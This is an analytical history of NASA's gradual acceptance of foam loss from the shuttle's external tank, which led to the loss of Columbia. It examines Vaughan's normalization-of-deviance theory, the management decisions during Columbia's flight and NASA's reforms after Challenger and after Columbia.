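Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again under economic strain and that few of the top officials exposed to the lessons of Challenger were still there. She later described this as a prediction of another accident. About 40 shuttle missions flew from the book's publication through Columbia's last flight. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as NASA's working engineers had told Feynman, the chance of losing at least one over those missions was about one in three. Her prediction could easily have come true even if her explanation was wrong. The decisions that led to the loss of Columbia are a harder test of her theory, because she had described in advance how such decisions would be made.

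## How foam loss came to be accepted, 1981–2003

If Vaughan was right about the O-rings, NASA could have repeated the mistake with a different part and different people. The foam on the shuttle's external tank is the obvious case to check, because it came off on most flights for almost 22 years despite written rules against it, and then caused the loss of Columbia. Most of the evidence comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and its report uses her term, so the report is not an independent check on her account. But it reprints many of the original slides, e-mails and transcripts, which readers can judge themselves.

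### The rules and the record

Besides the rule against debris from the tank's critical zone, NASA had a broader written requirement for the whole shuttle and its ground equipment. Designers had to prevent both from shedding ice or anything else that would endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission, or "adversely impact turnaround operations" (the work of preparing an orbiter to fly again). The limit of 0.006 foot-pounds for impacts on the heat shield was based on the assumption that only tiny pieces would ever hit it.

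NASA later defended foam loss on the grounds that it only caused extra maintenance, but the requirement's wording about turnaround prohibited even that kind of foam loss.

The first shuttle flight, made by Columbia in April 1981, violated these rules. Debris damaged the heat shield, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris would come off the tank. NASA went ahead with the second flight even though engineers knew about the debris by then.

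NASA had pictures from 79 missions, which showed foam loss on 65, showed none on eight and were unclear on six. The Board inferred foam loss on the other 14, and on the 34 missions without pictures, from marks on the orbiter's underside. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Foam probably caused most of this damage, though ice and launch-pad debris caused some of it.

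NASA responded to foam loss in the early years. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, described the problem to the Presidential Commission as an example of how well the program handled risk. Pieces of foam up to a foot long had come off several tanks in a row. NASA put a camera in the orbiter to confirm where they came from, and asked Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, what repairs would be acceptable. The response was careful, but Aldrich's account of it was already largely about how to patch the orbiter.

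### The bipod ramps

Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, the foam shaped by hand over the bipod fittings. The left ramp is known to have lost foam on six flights before Columbia's last.

| Flight | Foam missing | NASA's classification | Grounds for closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-flight anomaly | Workers had repaired the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | A patch up to 28 inches across that reached into the ramp | In-flight anomaly | Gaps under the foam may have trapped gas; engineers added vent holes |
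| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two in-flight anomalies, from two offices | "Accepted flight risk" (one office); not a safety issue (the other) |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed | None |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | None, because nobody noticed | None |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | An "action", not an anomaly | Still open when Columbia was launched |

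The repair that closed the STS-7 anomaly made that orbiter fit to fly again but could not have made foam loss less likely, because the next mission used a new tank.

The response to STS-32R was better because engineers at least proposed a cause. They thought gas trapped under the foam was expanding and popping pieces off, so they poked small holes to let it out. More than a decade later, the Board's experiments indicated that other mechanisms might be involved. When investigators cut open ramps on unused tanks, they found flaws beneath the surface that NASA had not known about.

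STS-50 came back with a gouge 9 inches long, 4.5 inches wide and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The Integration Office at Johnson closed its anomaly two days before the next launch. In its hazard report, the office noted that the damage was shallow and blamed poor venting, which the vent holes were supposed to have fixed. The tank project at Marshall closed a separate anomaly by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. This contradicted Johnson's position, which treated foam loss as an accepted risk. Either answer allowed the next flight to go ahead, so nobody had to settle which was right.

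The losses on STS-52 and STS-62 were discovered only after the Columbia accident, when the Board told NASA to review its old pictures. NASA had good enough images of the left ramp for only 72 of 113 missions. Foam was lost from the ramp on seven of those 72, or about 10 percent, including Columbia's last mission. Five of the seven losses were recorded on Columbia, probably because it carried a suitable camera earlier than most of the fleet, rather than because NASA had missed a pattern. NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

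### From safety issue to maintenance issue

The worst debris damage before 2003 came from booster insulation rather than foam. In December 1988, on STS-27R, insulation from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis, leaving 707 dents and knocking off one tile, which exposed the metal skin. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminum plate for an antenna, and the mission's commander, Hoot Gibson, later said that the skin might have burned through without the plate. NASA closed the anomaly because it was switching to a better material on the booster nose, which addressed the source of the debris. The investigating team also recommended that NASA look for ways to eliminate debris in general.

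Over the next few years NASA's language about foam became milder. In 1990 it began to describe foam damage as a turnaround issue, meaning a matter of maintenance between flights. After STS-42 lost two large pieces in January 1992, NASA launched the next mission with the foam anomaly still open, which it had never done before. In 1993 it closed anomalies from two flights partly because the foam loss was "in family". That label was meant for problems NASA understood, but NASA did not understand foam loss well enough to stop it.

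After STS-87, in November 1997, NASA worked to reduce foam loss but treated a return to the usual amount as a solution, which shows how far the standard had moved. Columbia had returned with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, and engineers classed the damage as out of family. They traced the extra shedding partly to a new gas used to make the foam, which NASA had adopted to reduce its use of ozone-damaging chemicals (the hand-sprayed bipod ramps still used the old gas). NASA kept the anomaly open through nine flights while engineers thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes. It closed the anomaly after STS-101 because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said was about the level before the change of gas.

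In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk. Debris alone would therefore destroy an orbiter roughly once in 2,500 missions. NASA's working engineers had told Feynman that the chance of losing a shuttle from any cause was 1 in 100, so a manager who knew the 1990 study could reasonably have thought other problems more urgent than debris.

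But the estimate covered only the tiles. The leading edges of the wings were made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), and an RCC panel failed on Columbia. The study also found that 15 percent of the tile area accounted for about 85 percent of the risk. A long record of harmless dents was therefore weak evidence of safety, because the danger depended mostly on where the next piece hit.

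NASA had one ambiguous warning about the RCC panels on the wings' leading edges. In March 1992, Atlantis returned from STS-45 with two gouges in a right wing panel, the larger nearly two inches across. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", and safety staff were still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found fragments of man-made metal in the panel, so foam probably did not cause the damage. But NASA had cleared the next flight without knowing what did.

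### The decision after STS-112

(NASA's flight numbers do not always follow the order of launch. STS-107, Columbia's last mission, flew after STS-112 and STS-113.)

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds into STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank. It left a hole in the ring's insulation about four inches wide and three inches deep. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with the three earlier bipod losses it knew about.

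Ron Dittemore, who now managed the shuttle program, chaired the meeting that considered this. Linda Ham, who would run the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, also attended. They decided not to declare an anomaly, but Dittemore assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

NASA had to deal with an anomaly before the next launch, but an action only had a due date. The action on the foam loss was due on December 5, after the planned November 10 launch of STS-113. Managers later moved the due date until after the planned return of STS-107, so NASA had chosen to fly two more missions before hearing why the foam had come off.

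The schedule gave managers a reason to avoid declaring an anomaly. STS-113 had to bring a crew home from the International Space Station before they passed a 180-day limit. NASA had also promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004. Meeting that date would take ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 program managers expected to be a month or two late, even with work over the holidays and a third daily shift.

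The Board inferred the influence of the schedule mostly from its timing. Its formal finding was only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions such as this one. The Board also gave another explanation, that managers had stopped thinking of foam as dangerous. Either would have been enough to explain the decision, and the two would have reinforced each other.

Declaring an anomaly might not have stopped STS-113, since NASA had closed earlier foam anomalies on weak grounds, but someone would have had to write down and defend the reasons for closing this one. Because NASA had classified the foam loss only as an action, the rules did not require managers to discuss it at the readiness review for STS-107, and the documents from that review do not mention it. O-ring erosion had similarly become so familiar by late 1985 that reviewers no longer heard about it as an anomaly.

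### The case for flying STS-113

The STS-113 review discussed the foam on October 31, 2002. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented two slides. He reported that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that the orbiter had come through 112 flights without dangerous foam damage, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp. The design of the ramps had not changed, and the workers who finished them each had more than 20 years' experience. He put the chance of another loss at "no higher/no lower" than before and concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

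The claim that the design was unchanged was false, because NASA had changed the ramps several years earlier. Even if the design had stayed the same, that would have been a poor reason to think it safe, because it was shedding foam.

The safe flights were weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they seemed. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 100 on every flight, NASA would still have had about a one in three chance of completing 112 flights safely. The three bipod losses were almost no evidence that such losses were safe, because even if half of all such losses destroyed the orbiter, there would be a one in eight chance that three in a row did no harm.

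The safety office at headquarters made things worse by calculating a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It considered only the 61 flights since the previous loss NASA knew about, which left out the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. It assumed the right ramp was as likely to shed foam as the left, although nobody had ever seen it do so. The 99 percent figure apparently came from counting one loss among 61 flights with two ramps each, a rate of less than 1 percent. The office also counted flights without pictures as flights without foam loss. Investigators later found a rate of about 10 percent, more than ten times the rate the office had used.

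Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, questioned Smelser's argument and asked for an assessment of the hazard. An engineering manager at Johnson later recalled that the tank project was "severely wire brushed" (reprimanded) at the review for saying that foam had never been a safety issue. The participants finally agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk.

NASA was more honest in using this label, since it admitted that foam could damage the orbiter. But an accepted risk was supposed to be unlikely to recur, and according to the slides, another loss was as likely as ever. The objection changed only the wording of the decision. NASA did not change the tank or update the 1992 hazard report.

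In January 2003, while Columbia was in orbit, Ham reread the slides and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." Both had attended the review, and neither had questioned the rationale. Foam loss could therefore be accepted without everyone finding the argument convincing, as long as nobody with the authority to reject it did so.

### The strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a case study based on the accident report, a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide came off the left bipod ramp 81.7 seconds after launch. A fraction of a second later, it hit the underside of the left wing, around RCC panels 5 to 9, at more than 400 miles per hour.

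Engineers modeled the foam as a block of 1,200 cubic inches with a density of 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, moving at about 700 feet per second. That block weighs about 1.7 pounds and carries about 12,700 foot-pounds of energy, roughly two million times the 0.006 foot-pounds that the heat shield was required to withstand. Because the foam struck at a shallow angle, only part of this energy drove it into the wing, but even at 20 degrees that part would be about 250,000 times the design limit.

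Nobody saw the strike until the next morning, when the photo group found it on film. Of the three tracking cameras positioned to film it, one had lost sight of Columbia, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing. The group had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in the climb. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, correctly classed the strike as "out of family".

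Under NASA's procedures, this should have led to a "Tiger Team" that had defined duties and reported to the shuttle program. Instead, engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team that no program manager directed. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team together.

By that afternoon, before the team had done any analysis, senior managers were already saying that the strike was not a safety concern, citing the toughness of RCC and the energy of the impact. Someone wrote in a note for the next shift in the engineering support room that if the debris was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem". The writer judged the risk only by what the debris was made of, although the original requirement allowed no foam debris of this size.

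According to a log entry made three days later, the piece looked similar in size to the one from STS-112. The comparison made the strike seem more familiar, but the foam on STS-112 had hit a booster attachment, not a wing.

### A model outside its range

To estimate the damage, analysts at Boeing used an equation called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* *ρ*^0.27 (*V* − *V\**)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

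Here *p* is the depth of the hole. *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V\** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density.

For debris of a given shape, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The test cylinders were at most three-eighths of an inch across and three inches long, but the analysts entered a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long. At the same density and speed, the equation predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the larger cylinder. Nobody knew whether this was right, because engineers had never tested the equation on debris larger than 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times that volume.

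Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum beneath. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the stronger material at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the tests had used small pieces against single tiles, so they could not show that Crater would also overestimate the damage from something the size of a large cooler. NASA's margin for O-ring erosion had a similar flaw, because it came from a test that left out the conditions in which a ring was most likely to fail.

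The analysis of the leading edge was even less thorough. Engineers used a similar equation, which they had checked in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would go through RCC at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and so would not go through even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the leading edge any further.

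The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and this was the first mission in which the California engineers were not directly involved. The new team had inherited the tool and its reputation for cautious estimates. They told managers how far outside the test range they were working, but they didn't have enough experience to know how much it mattered.

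### The requests for pictures

The team could have reduced much of this uncertainty by looking at the wing. Military telescopes and satellites could photograph an orbiter in space, and three people asked for such pictures:

- On January 17 Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On January 21 Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, who ran systems integration at Johnson, on behalf of his employees on the Debris Assessment Team.
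- Later that day Rocha e-mailed his own manager, Paul Shack, on behalf of the whole team. He asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help, and mentioned that some "old timers" remembered NASA getting it in the early 1980s.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On January 22 Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures. All of them said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures.

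The team then heard that it would need to show a "mandatory need". Its members wanted pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but they could not call the pictures mandatory without evidence of danger. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He said afterwards that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

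On January 29, William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, received another offer of military help with taking pictures. Because the Mission Management Team had already decided that there was no safety issue, he accepted only if the work did not interfere with anything else, and nobody took the pictures.

Ham's other reason was that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. After the accident, NASA studied this at the Board's request and found that Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until February 15, and that Atlantis could have been ready to launch by February 10. A rescue would have been difficult and would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem, but it would have been conceivable if NASA had identified the damage within the first six days. A repair in orbit would have been much riskier.

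NASA had reacted differently to the debris strike on STS-27R in 1988, when it told the crew to inspect the orbiter on their second day in space. That crew had a camera on a robot arm. Columbia did not carry an arm on its last flight, but NASA judged in its study that the astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. The Board thought the contrast showed a loss of institutional memory. That may be right, but people at NASA were also probably at their most cautious in 1988, because STS-27R was only the second flight after Challenger.

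### The managers' conclusion

On January 22 Ham asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light for any loss of it to endanger the orbiter. Austin answered "NO", explaining that the program had reviewed debris many times and had never been able to rule out a catastrophe. Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert managers trusted most, wrote that there were 200 to 400 places on the underside where deep enough damage could destroy the vehicle and its crew, but he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights.

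The people in charge had a fairly accurate written description of the danger but thought it did not apply this time, largely because earlier strikes had turned out all right. They also relied on Schomburg, who knew tiles but was not an expert on RCC.

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results on the morning of January 24, with engineers filling the room and lining the hallway outside. The team concluded that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, and stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized this for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant the damage was only a turnaround issue, and he said it did. The official minutes do not include this discussion. By the time of the meeting, a flight director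 had e-mailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

Engineers shared some of the responsibility with managers. On January 26 Rocha himself wrote that the last part of the analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, and other engineers agreed the next day when a manager asked them. Most of them still wanted pictures and doubted the information behind the conclusion they had accepted.

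Elsewhere at NASA, Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at the Langley center, worried that heat might have reached Columbia's wheels. He arranged simulations of landings with two flat tires, which were run after hours because astronauts were using the simulator during the day. He circulated the encouraging results fairly widely but shared the worst result only with his managers and a few engineers at Johnson. None of his concerns reached the Mission Management Team.

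One exchange comes close to showing an expert teach newcomers the lower standard. Boeing's analysts, whose model had predicted a hole through the tile, asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if managers had already decided the damage was minor. By their account, he replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise. It is a single remark, and he may have meant only that the practice would do them good. But he was telling them that their worry came from inexperience.

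### Foam and O-rings compared

| | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the drift | About eight years; 24 flights before Challenger's last | Almost 22 years; 112 flights before Columbia's last |
| Turnover of staff | Several key people stayed from beginning to end | New program leaders and a new damage-analysis team, but many veterans |
| Strength of the dissent | Early demands for a redesign; engineers opposed the last launch | Objections to labels; three requests for pictures |
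| State of the written rule | Formally waived in 1983, with a limit on erosion from 1984 | Still in force, and broken on every flight |

The clearest difference between the foam case and Challenger is whether NASA followed its written rules. NASA did not change its requirements on foam, but added labels such as "accepted risk" in other documents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not followed its own rules on foam, and that no mission had ever met the debris requirements. Vaughan's main claim about Challenger was that managers had complied with NASA's rules. The foam case fits that claim less well than it fits her description of how people come to accept an anomaly.

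Foam loss came to be accepted over a period long enough for a new generation to take over, but the evidence on turnover is mixed. Aldrich had given way to Dittemore, and the Houston analysts were new to their job, but the workers who finished the ramps had been doing such work since at least the early 1980s. Jeff Howell, the director of Johnson, said at a hearing in March 2003 that a very large number of his civil servants could retire within several years (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume VI*, 2003). Many of them must have remembered when foam loss was alarming.

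Much of what carried over from one flight to the next was written down. Ham went back to the STS-113 slides for an argument about foam, and the STS-113 review had drawn on the 1992 hazard report. Because a written precedent can preserve a lowered standard whether or not the staff change, it is hard to tell from this case how much newcomers learned from their colleagues.

Dissent was weaker over foam than over the O-rings, although safety norms for foam had been drifting for much longer. Perhaps people object less to a practice the longer they have lived with it, but engineers also had less reason for alarm. O-ring damage had reached a backup seal within four years of the first flight, while foam had mostly left dents that workers could repair before the next launch.

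## NASA's reforms after each accident, 1986–2026

NASA changed a great deal after the Challenger accident in 1986, but by 2003 it had reversed or weakened several of the reforms that might have caught the foam problem. Vaughan reports in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* that after the loss of Columbia, many people at the agency believed the accident had nothing in common with Challenger's. They thought NASA had changed too much to repeat the mistake.

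### What became of the Challenger reforms

NASA took 32 months to redesign and test the booster joint before the shuttle flew again in September 1988, and it also reorganized the program. The table lists the main reforms and their later history, mostly as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and Vaughan described them.

| Reform after Challenger | By the time of Columbia |
|---|---|
| A redesigned booster joint | Still in use, with no further accident |
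| Headquarters ran the shuttle program, as in the Apollo era | Johnson had taken it back in 1996 |
| A safety office at headquarters | It had never had direct authority over the centers' safety staff |
| More safety staff | NASA had cut them again |
| A system for tracking trends in anomalies | It had deteriorated as NASA lost people and contractors took over safety work |
| Engineers at every level of the Flight Readiness Review, and an astronaut at the final one | Senior managers still depended on risk assessments from below |
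| A promise to treat the shuttle as experimental | NASA again planned as if the shuttle could keep to fixed dates |

The safety office was weak from the start. The Presidential Commission had asked for one with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Instead, each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check.

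Vaughan thinks the Commission's report was part of the problem. The Commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, but did not mention that the White House and Congress set those resources. It blamed individual managers for failing to pass on information, and did not list NASA's culture among the things to fix. It also had no particular reason to look at foam, since Arnold Aldrich had presented foam loss as a risk that NASA handled well.

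### The cuts of the 1990s

In 1991, less than three years after the shuttle's return to flight, NASA set a goal of saving 3 to 5 percent of the shuttle budget each year for five years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the goal was a reaction to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Presidential Commission and that too many layers of safety inspection had bloated the program.

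The end of the Cold War made money harder to get, but NASA kept both the shuttle and its plans for a space station. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any cost overruns on the station had to come out of the budget for human spaceflight. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget, so its funding was used to cover the overruns. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole.

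Most of the savings came from cutting jobs:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff, all sites | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at Johnson | 1,330 | 738 | −45% |
| NASA staff at Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA staff at Marshall | 874 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

NASA's own workforce shrank faster than the contractor workforce it oversaw. Some of these cuts may have done little harm, since a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had achieved the first rounds mostly through efficiencies and consolidation.

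In March 1995, a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended handing operations to a single company, with much less NASA oversight, and cutting the safety organization "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel responded that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that August. Separate teams of NASA and contractor engineers at Kennedy had always checked each other's work, and Garcia thought that removing this check would affect safety.

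NASA followed Kraft's advice and, on October 1, 1996, signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company took over most of the work of preparing and operating the shuttle, including safety inspections that NASA employees used to do. It had to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it also kept 35 percent of whatever it saved. By one estimate, the contract saved NASA more than $1 billion in six years.

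In February of the same year, NASA had moved management of the program from headquarters back to Johnson, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, objected that this was "a safety issue" and resigned when he lost the argument. He too had argued partly from past success, saying that NASA had run the program from headquarters for ten years without a mishap. He returned in 2002 as NASA's top safety official, and that October he questioned the case for flying with foam loss.

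Outsiders had warned that another accident was likely. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that if the shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing another one within 34 flights. After returning to flight, NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle. At that level of reliability, the chance of such a run was about one in six, but the run must have made the warnings look too cautious.

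By 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted that the cuts had gone too far, and they announced that the human spaceflight centers would hire several hundred people. The safety organization was still understaffed in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found people holding more than one safety job, in one case at least three, and was surprised at how long NASA took to compile trend data.

The job cuts better explain why nobody reversed the acceptance of foam loss than why it began. According to Vaughan, NASA defined foam damage to the tiles as a maintenance problem after the first shuttle flight in 1981, and in early 1992 it launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open. Most of the cuts came after that launch.

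### History as cause

The Board devoted a chapter of its report, "History as Cause", to the similarities between the two accidents. According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan largely wrote it. Its argument runs from the budget down to the individual engineer:

1. The White House and Congress approved ambitious plans for NASA but strictly limited the money.
2. NASA's leaders responded by stressing schedule and efficiency, hiring contractors to do more of the work, and cutting safety staff.
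3. These choices affected which problems managers treated as urgent and who was in a position to challenge them.
4. Engineers and managers accepted an anomaly under these conditions, and the acceptance became part of the experience against which they judged the next one. The Board compared this experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger problems.

If this is right, replacing managers changes little, and redesigning a joint removes one danger but leaves in place the process by which NASA accepted it. NASA had appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy after Challenger, and the Board concluded that NASA's problems could not "be solved simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". It added that individuals were still responsible for their actions.

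The Board also noticed that the many changes NASA had made after 1986 gave people one more reason to believe that the system was safe.

The comparison is good evidence against blaming a few bad managers. The failing part, the contractor and most of the senior managers were different in 2003, but NASA had again accepted an anomaly that its specifications did not allow. The comparison is weaker evidence for the Board's explanation, partly because Vaughan described both accidents in the same terms. Budget and schedule pressure alone also cannot explain why NASA grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts in the fuel lines but not over foam. Vaughan's distinction between clear and ambiguous dangers may explain this, but it is hard to test with two accidents.

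### Did newcomers inherit the foam norm?

The Board described culture as a force that persists "through reorganizations and the departure of key personnel". It inferred this because practices from 1986 were present again in 2003. It did not trace how any newcomer came to regard foam as harmless, or compare what new and long-serving engineers believed. Its evidence therefore doesn't show whether newcomers learned this view from colleagues or reached it on their own.

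NASA's staffing record makes inheritance even harder to establish. The agency had a hiring freeze for most of the 1990s and cut its workforce by 25 percent through attrition, early retirement and buyouts. NASA therefore had few new employees to teach during much of the period when foam loss became routine. Turnover mostly removed people who remembered how things used to be. Contractors brought in new people, such as the Boeing analysts in Houston who estimated the damage to Columbia, but their inexperience with the model they used is better documented than anything they learned about foam.

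The norm could have lasted even if few newcomers learned it, because veterans who had accepted foam loss in the 1980s could have kept accepting it.

### The reforms after Columbia

Before 2003 the same managers were responsible for cost, schedule and safety. The Board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would make the final decisions on technical requirements and any waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so it could refuse a waiver without missing a deadline of its own. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have the direct authority that the Presidential Commission had asked for in 1986.

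NASA heard that the Board would recommend a new safety body and hurried to set one up, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, before the Board published its report. When the report came out, NASA learned that the Board had recommended something different, and according to Vaughan, people inside the agency resisted converting the center. NASA kept it and began work on a separate technical authority.

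The center was still a promising idea. One of its tasks was to recheck recurring anomalies that engineers had classed as harmless since the start of the shuttle program. If normalization of deviance works as Vaughan says, these are the right problems to check, because nobody is worried about them. But the center had expertise, not control over the program. When its representative Ralph Roe formally asked the program to stop and evaluate its new computer models of debris, the program ignored him, and only limited reviews followed later.

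NASA's leaders struggled to follow the instruction to change the agency's culture. Most were engineers, and Vaughan thought the idea seemed "fuzzy" to them. On December 16, 2003, NASA invited companies to bid for a study of its culture, with proposals due on January 6, a deadline it then extended by ten days. It wanted data showing cultural change within six months, in time for the planned return to flight. Vaughan pointed out that this timetable was itself an example of the schedule pressure NASA was trying to fix.

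The winning company used a survey, which 40 percent of staff answered at first. Vaughan doubted that it would find much, because people often cannot see the assumptions they share with everyone around them. She preferred to have outsiders spend time in the agency, watching and interviewing people. Although this is her own method, her objection is reasonable, because an engineer who thinks foam loss is normal will not report it as a cultural problem.

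### The dissent of 2005

NASA appointed an outside task group to judge whether it had carried out the 15 recommendations that the Board wanted completed before the next flight. Seven of its members, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), added a long, critical statement to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*. They accepted that the improvements to the shuttle were real and often significant, and they praised the formal, well-documented work on some parts of the boosters and the tank. But they thought that NASA's leaders had concentrated on completing the recommendations and missed the habits that had made them necessary.

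They particularly disliked the phrase "best effort". NASA had promised to meet all 15 recommendations before knowing whether it could. When some proved too hard, managers relabeled requirements as goals, or avoided writing requirements down in case they could not meet them. For example, when it was clear that a way to repair the heat shield in orbit would not be ready, the program stopped requiring it for the next flight.

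NASA made this worse by changing the launch date of the next flight, STS-114, 14 times between the accident and the launch. Engineers usually thought they had only a few months, so they chose solutions they could finish quickly. The grounding lasted almost two and a half years, and several engineers told the task group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had that long.

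The program recognized only after 113 flights that the tank's foam could not meet the rule against dangerous debris. It first added a limit of 1,500 foot-pounds on the impact energy of debris from the tank. That is 250,000 times the impact energy that the original heat-shield requirement assumed, and about an eighth of the total energy of the foam that hit Columbia. Unvalidated models suggested that the wing's leading edge could survive such an impact. Tests then showed that it could not reliably do so, but engineers had already modified tanks to meet the limit.

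Managers next considered a permanent waiver exempting the tank. When that proved controversial, they considered writing an "exception" into the top-level rule. In June 2005, with the shuttle already on the launch pad, they were still discussing how to record such exemptions.

NASA had ignored for two decades that the tank broke the rule, so admitting it was more honest. The dissenters complained that NASA was fitting the rule to the hardware. In a related case, previous reviewers had criticized the program for having too many waivers, so the tank project listed its certification gaps in a "Verification Limitations Document", partly to avoid requesting waivers. This kept the number of waivers down, but that number no longer reflected how many requirements the tank failed to meet. Reformers who count waivers may therefore get fewer of them without getting a safer vehicle.

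Crippen and colleagues also came closer than the Board to showing how a lower standard might pass to younger staff. At a certification review in February 2005, a senior manager said that "Items don't have to be certified to fly" and that waivers were available even for the safety certification, and nobody objected. The dissenters argued that engineers learn good practice on the job, much as apprentices do, and that NASA's leaders were teaching the opposite. A junior engineer at that meeting could easily have learned from the silence that this was the working standard, but the dissenters did not follow up on what anyone there learned.

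They were a minority of the group and wrote with some hindsight, but they finished before STS-114 flew, so the flight's outcome could not have influenced them.

One of the dissenters' examples suggests that changing people can make a difference. The program knew that ice could fall from the liquid oxygen line on the side of the tank, but relied on a simple "drip lip" of doubtful value. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, insisted that managers treat the ice as potentially critical debris. NASA took the shuttle back from the pad and installed a heater. The dissenters thought that without him, NASA might have launched without acknowledging the known danger.

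### STS-114

About two minutes after Discovery lifted off on July 26, 2005, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound came off a long ramp on the side of its external tank. It missed the orbiter. NASA had rebuilt the area around the bipod, the source of the foam that destroyed Columbia, but had left this ramp in place.

The foam loss was a bad result for a program that had spent more than two years and at least $1.5 billion on returning to flight. It confirmed the dissenters' doubts about claims that the tank was the "safest ever", or even "fixed". But NASA treated foam loss as alarming again, at least for a while. It stopped launching the next day, which it had not done after STS-112 in 2002, and the shuttle did not fly again until July 2006, after NASA had removed the ramp.

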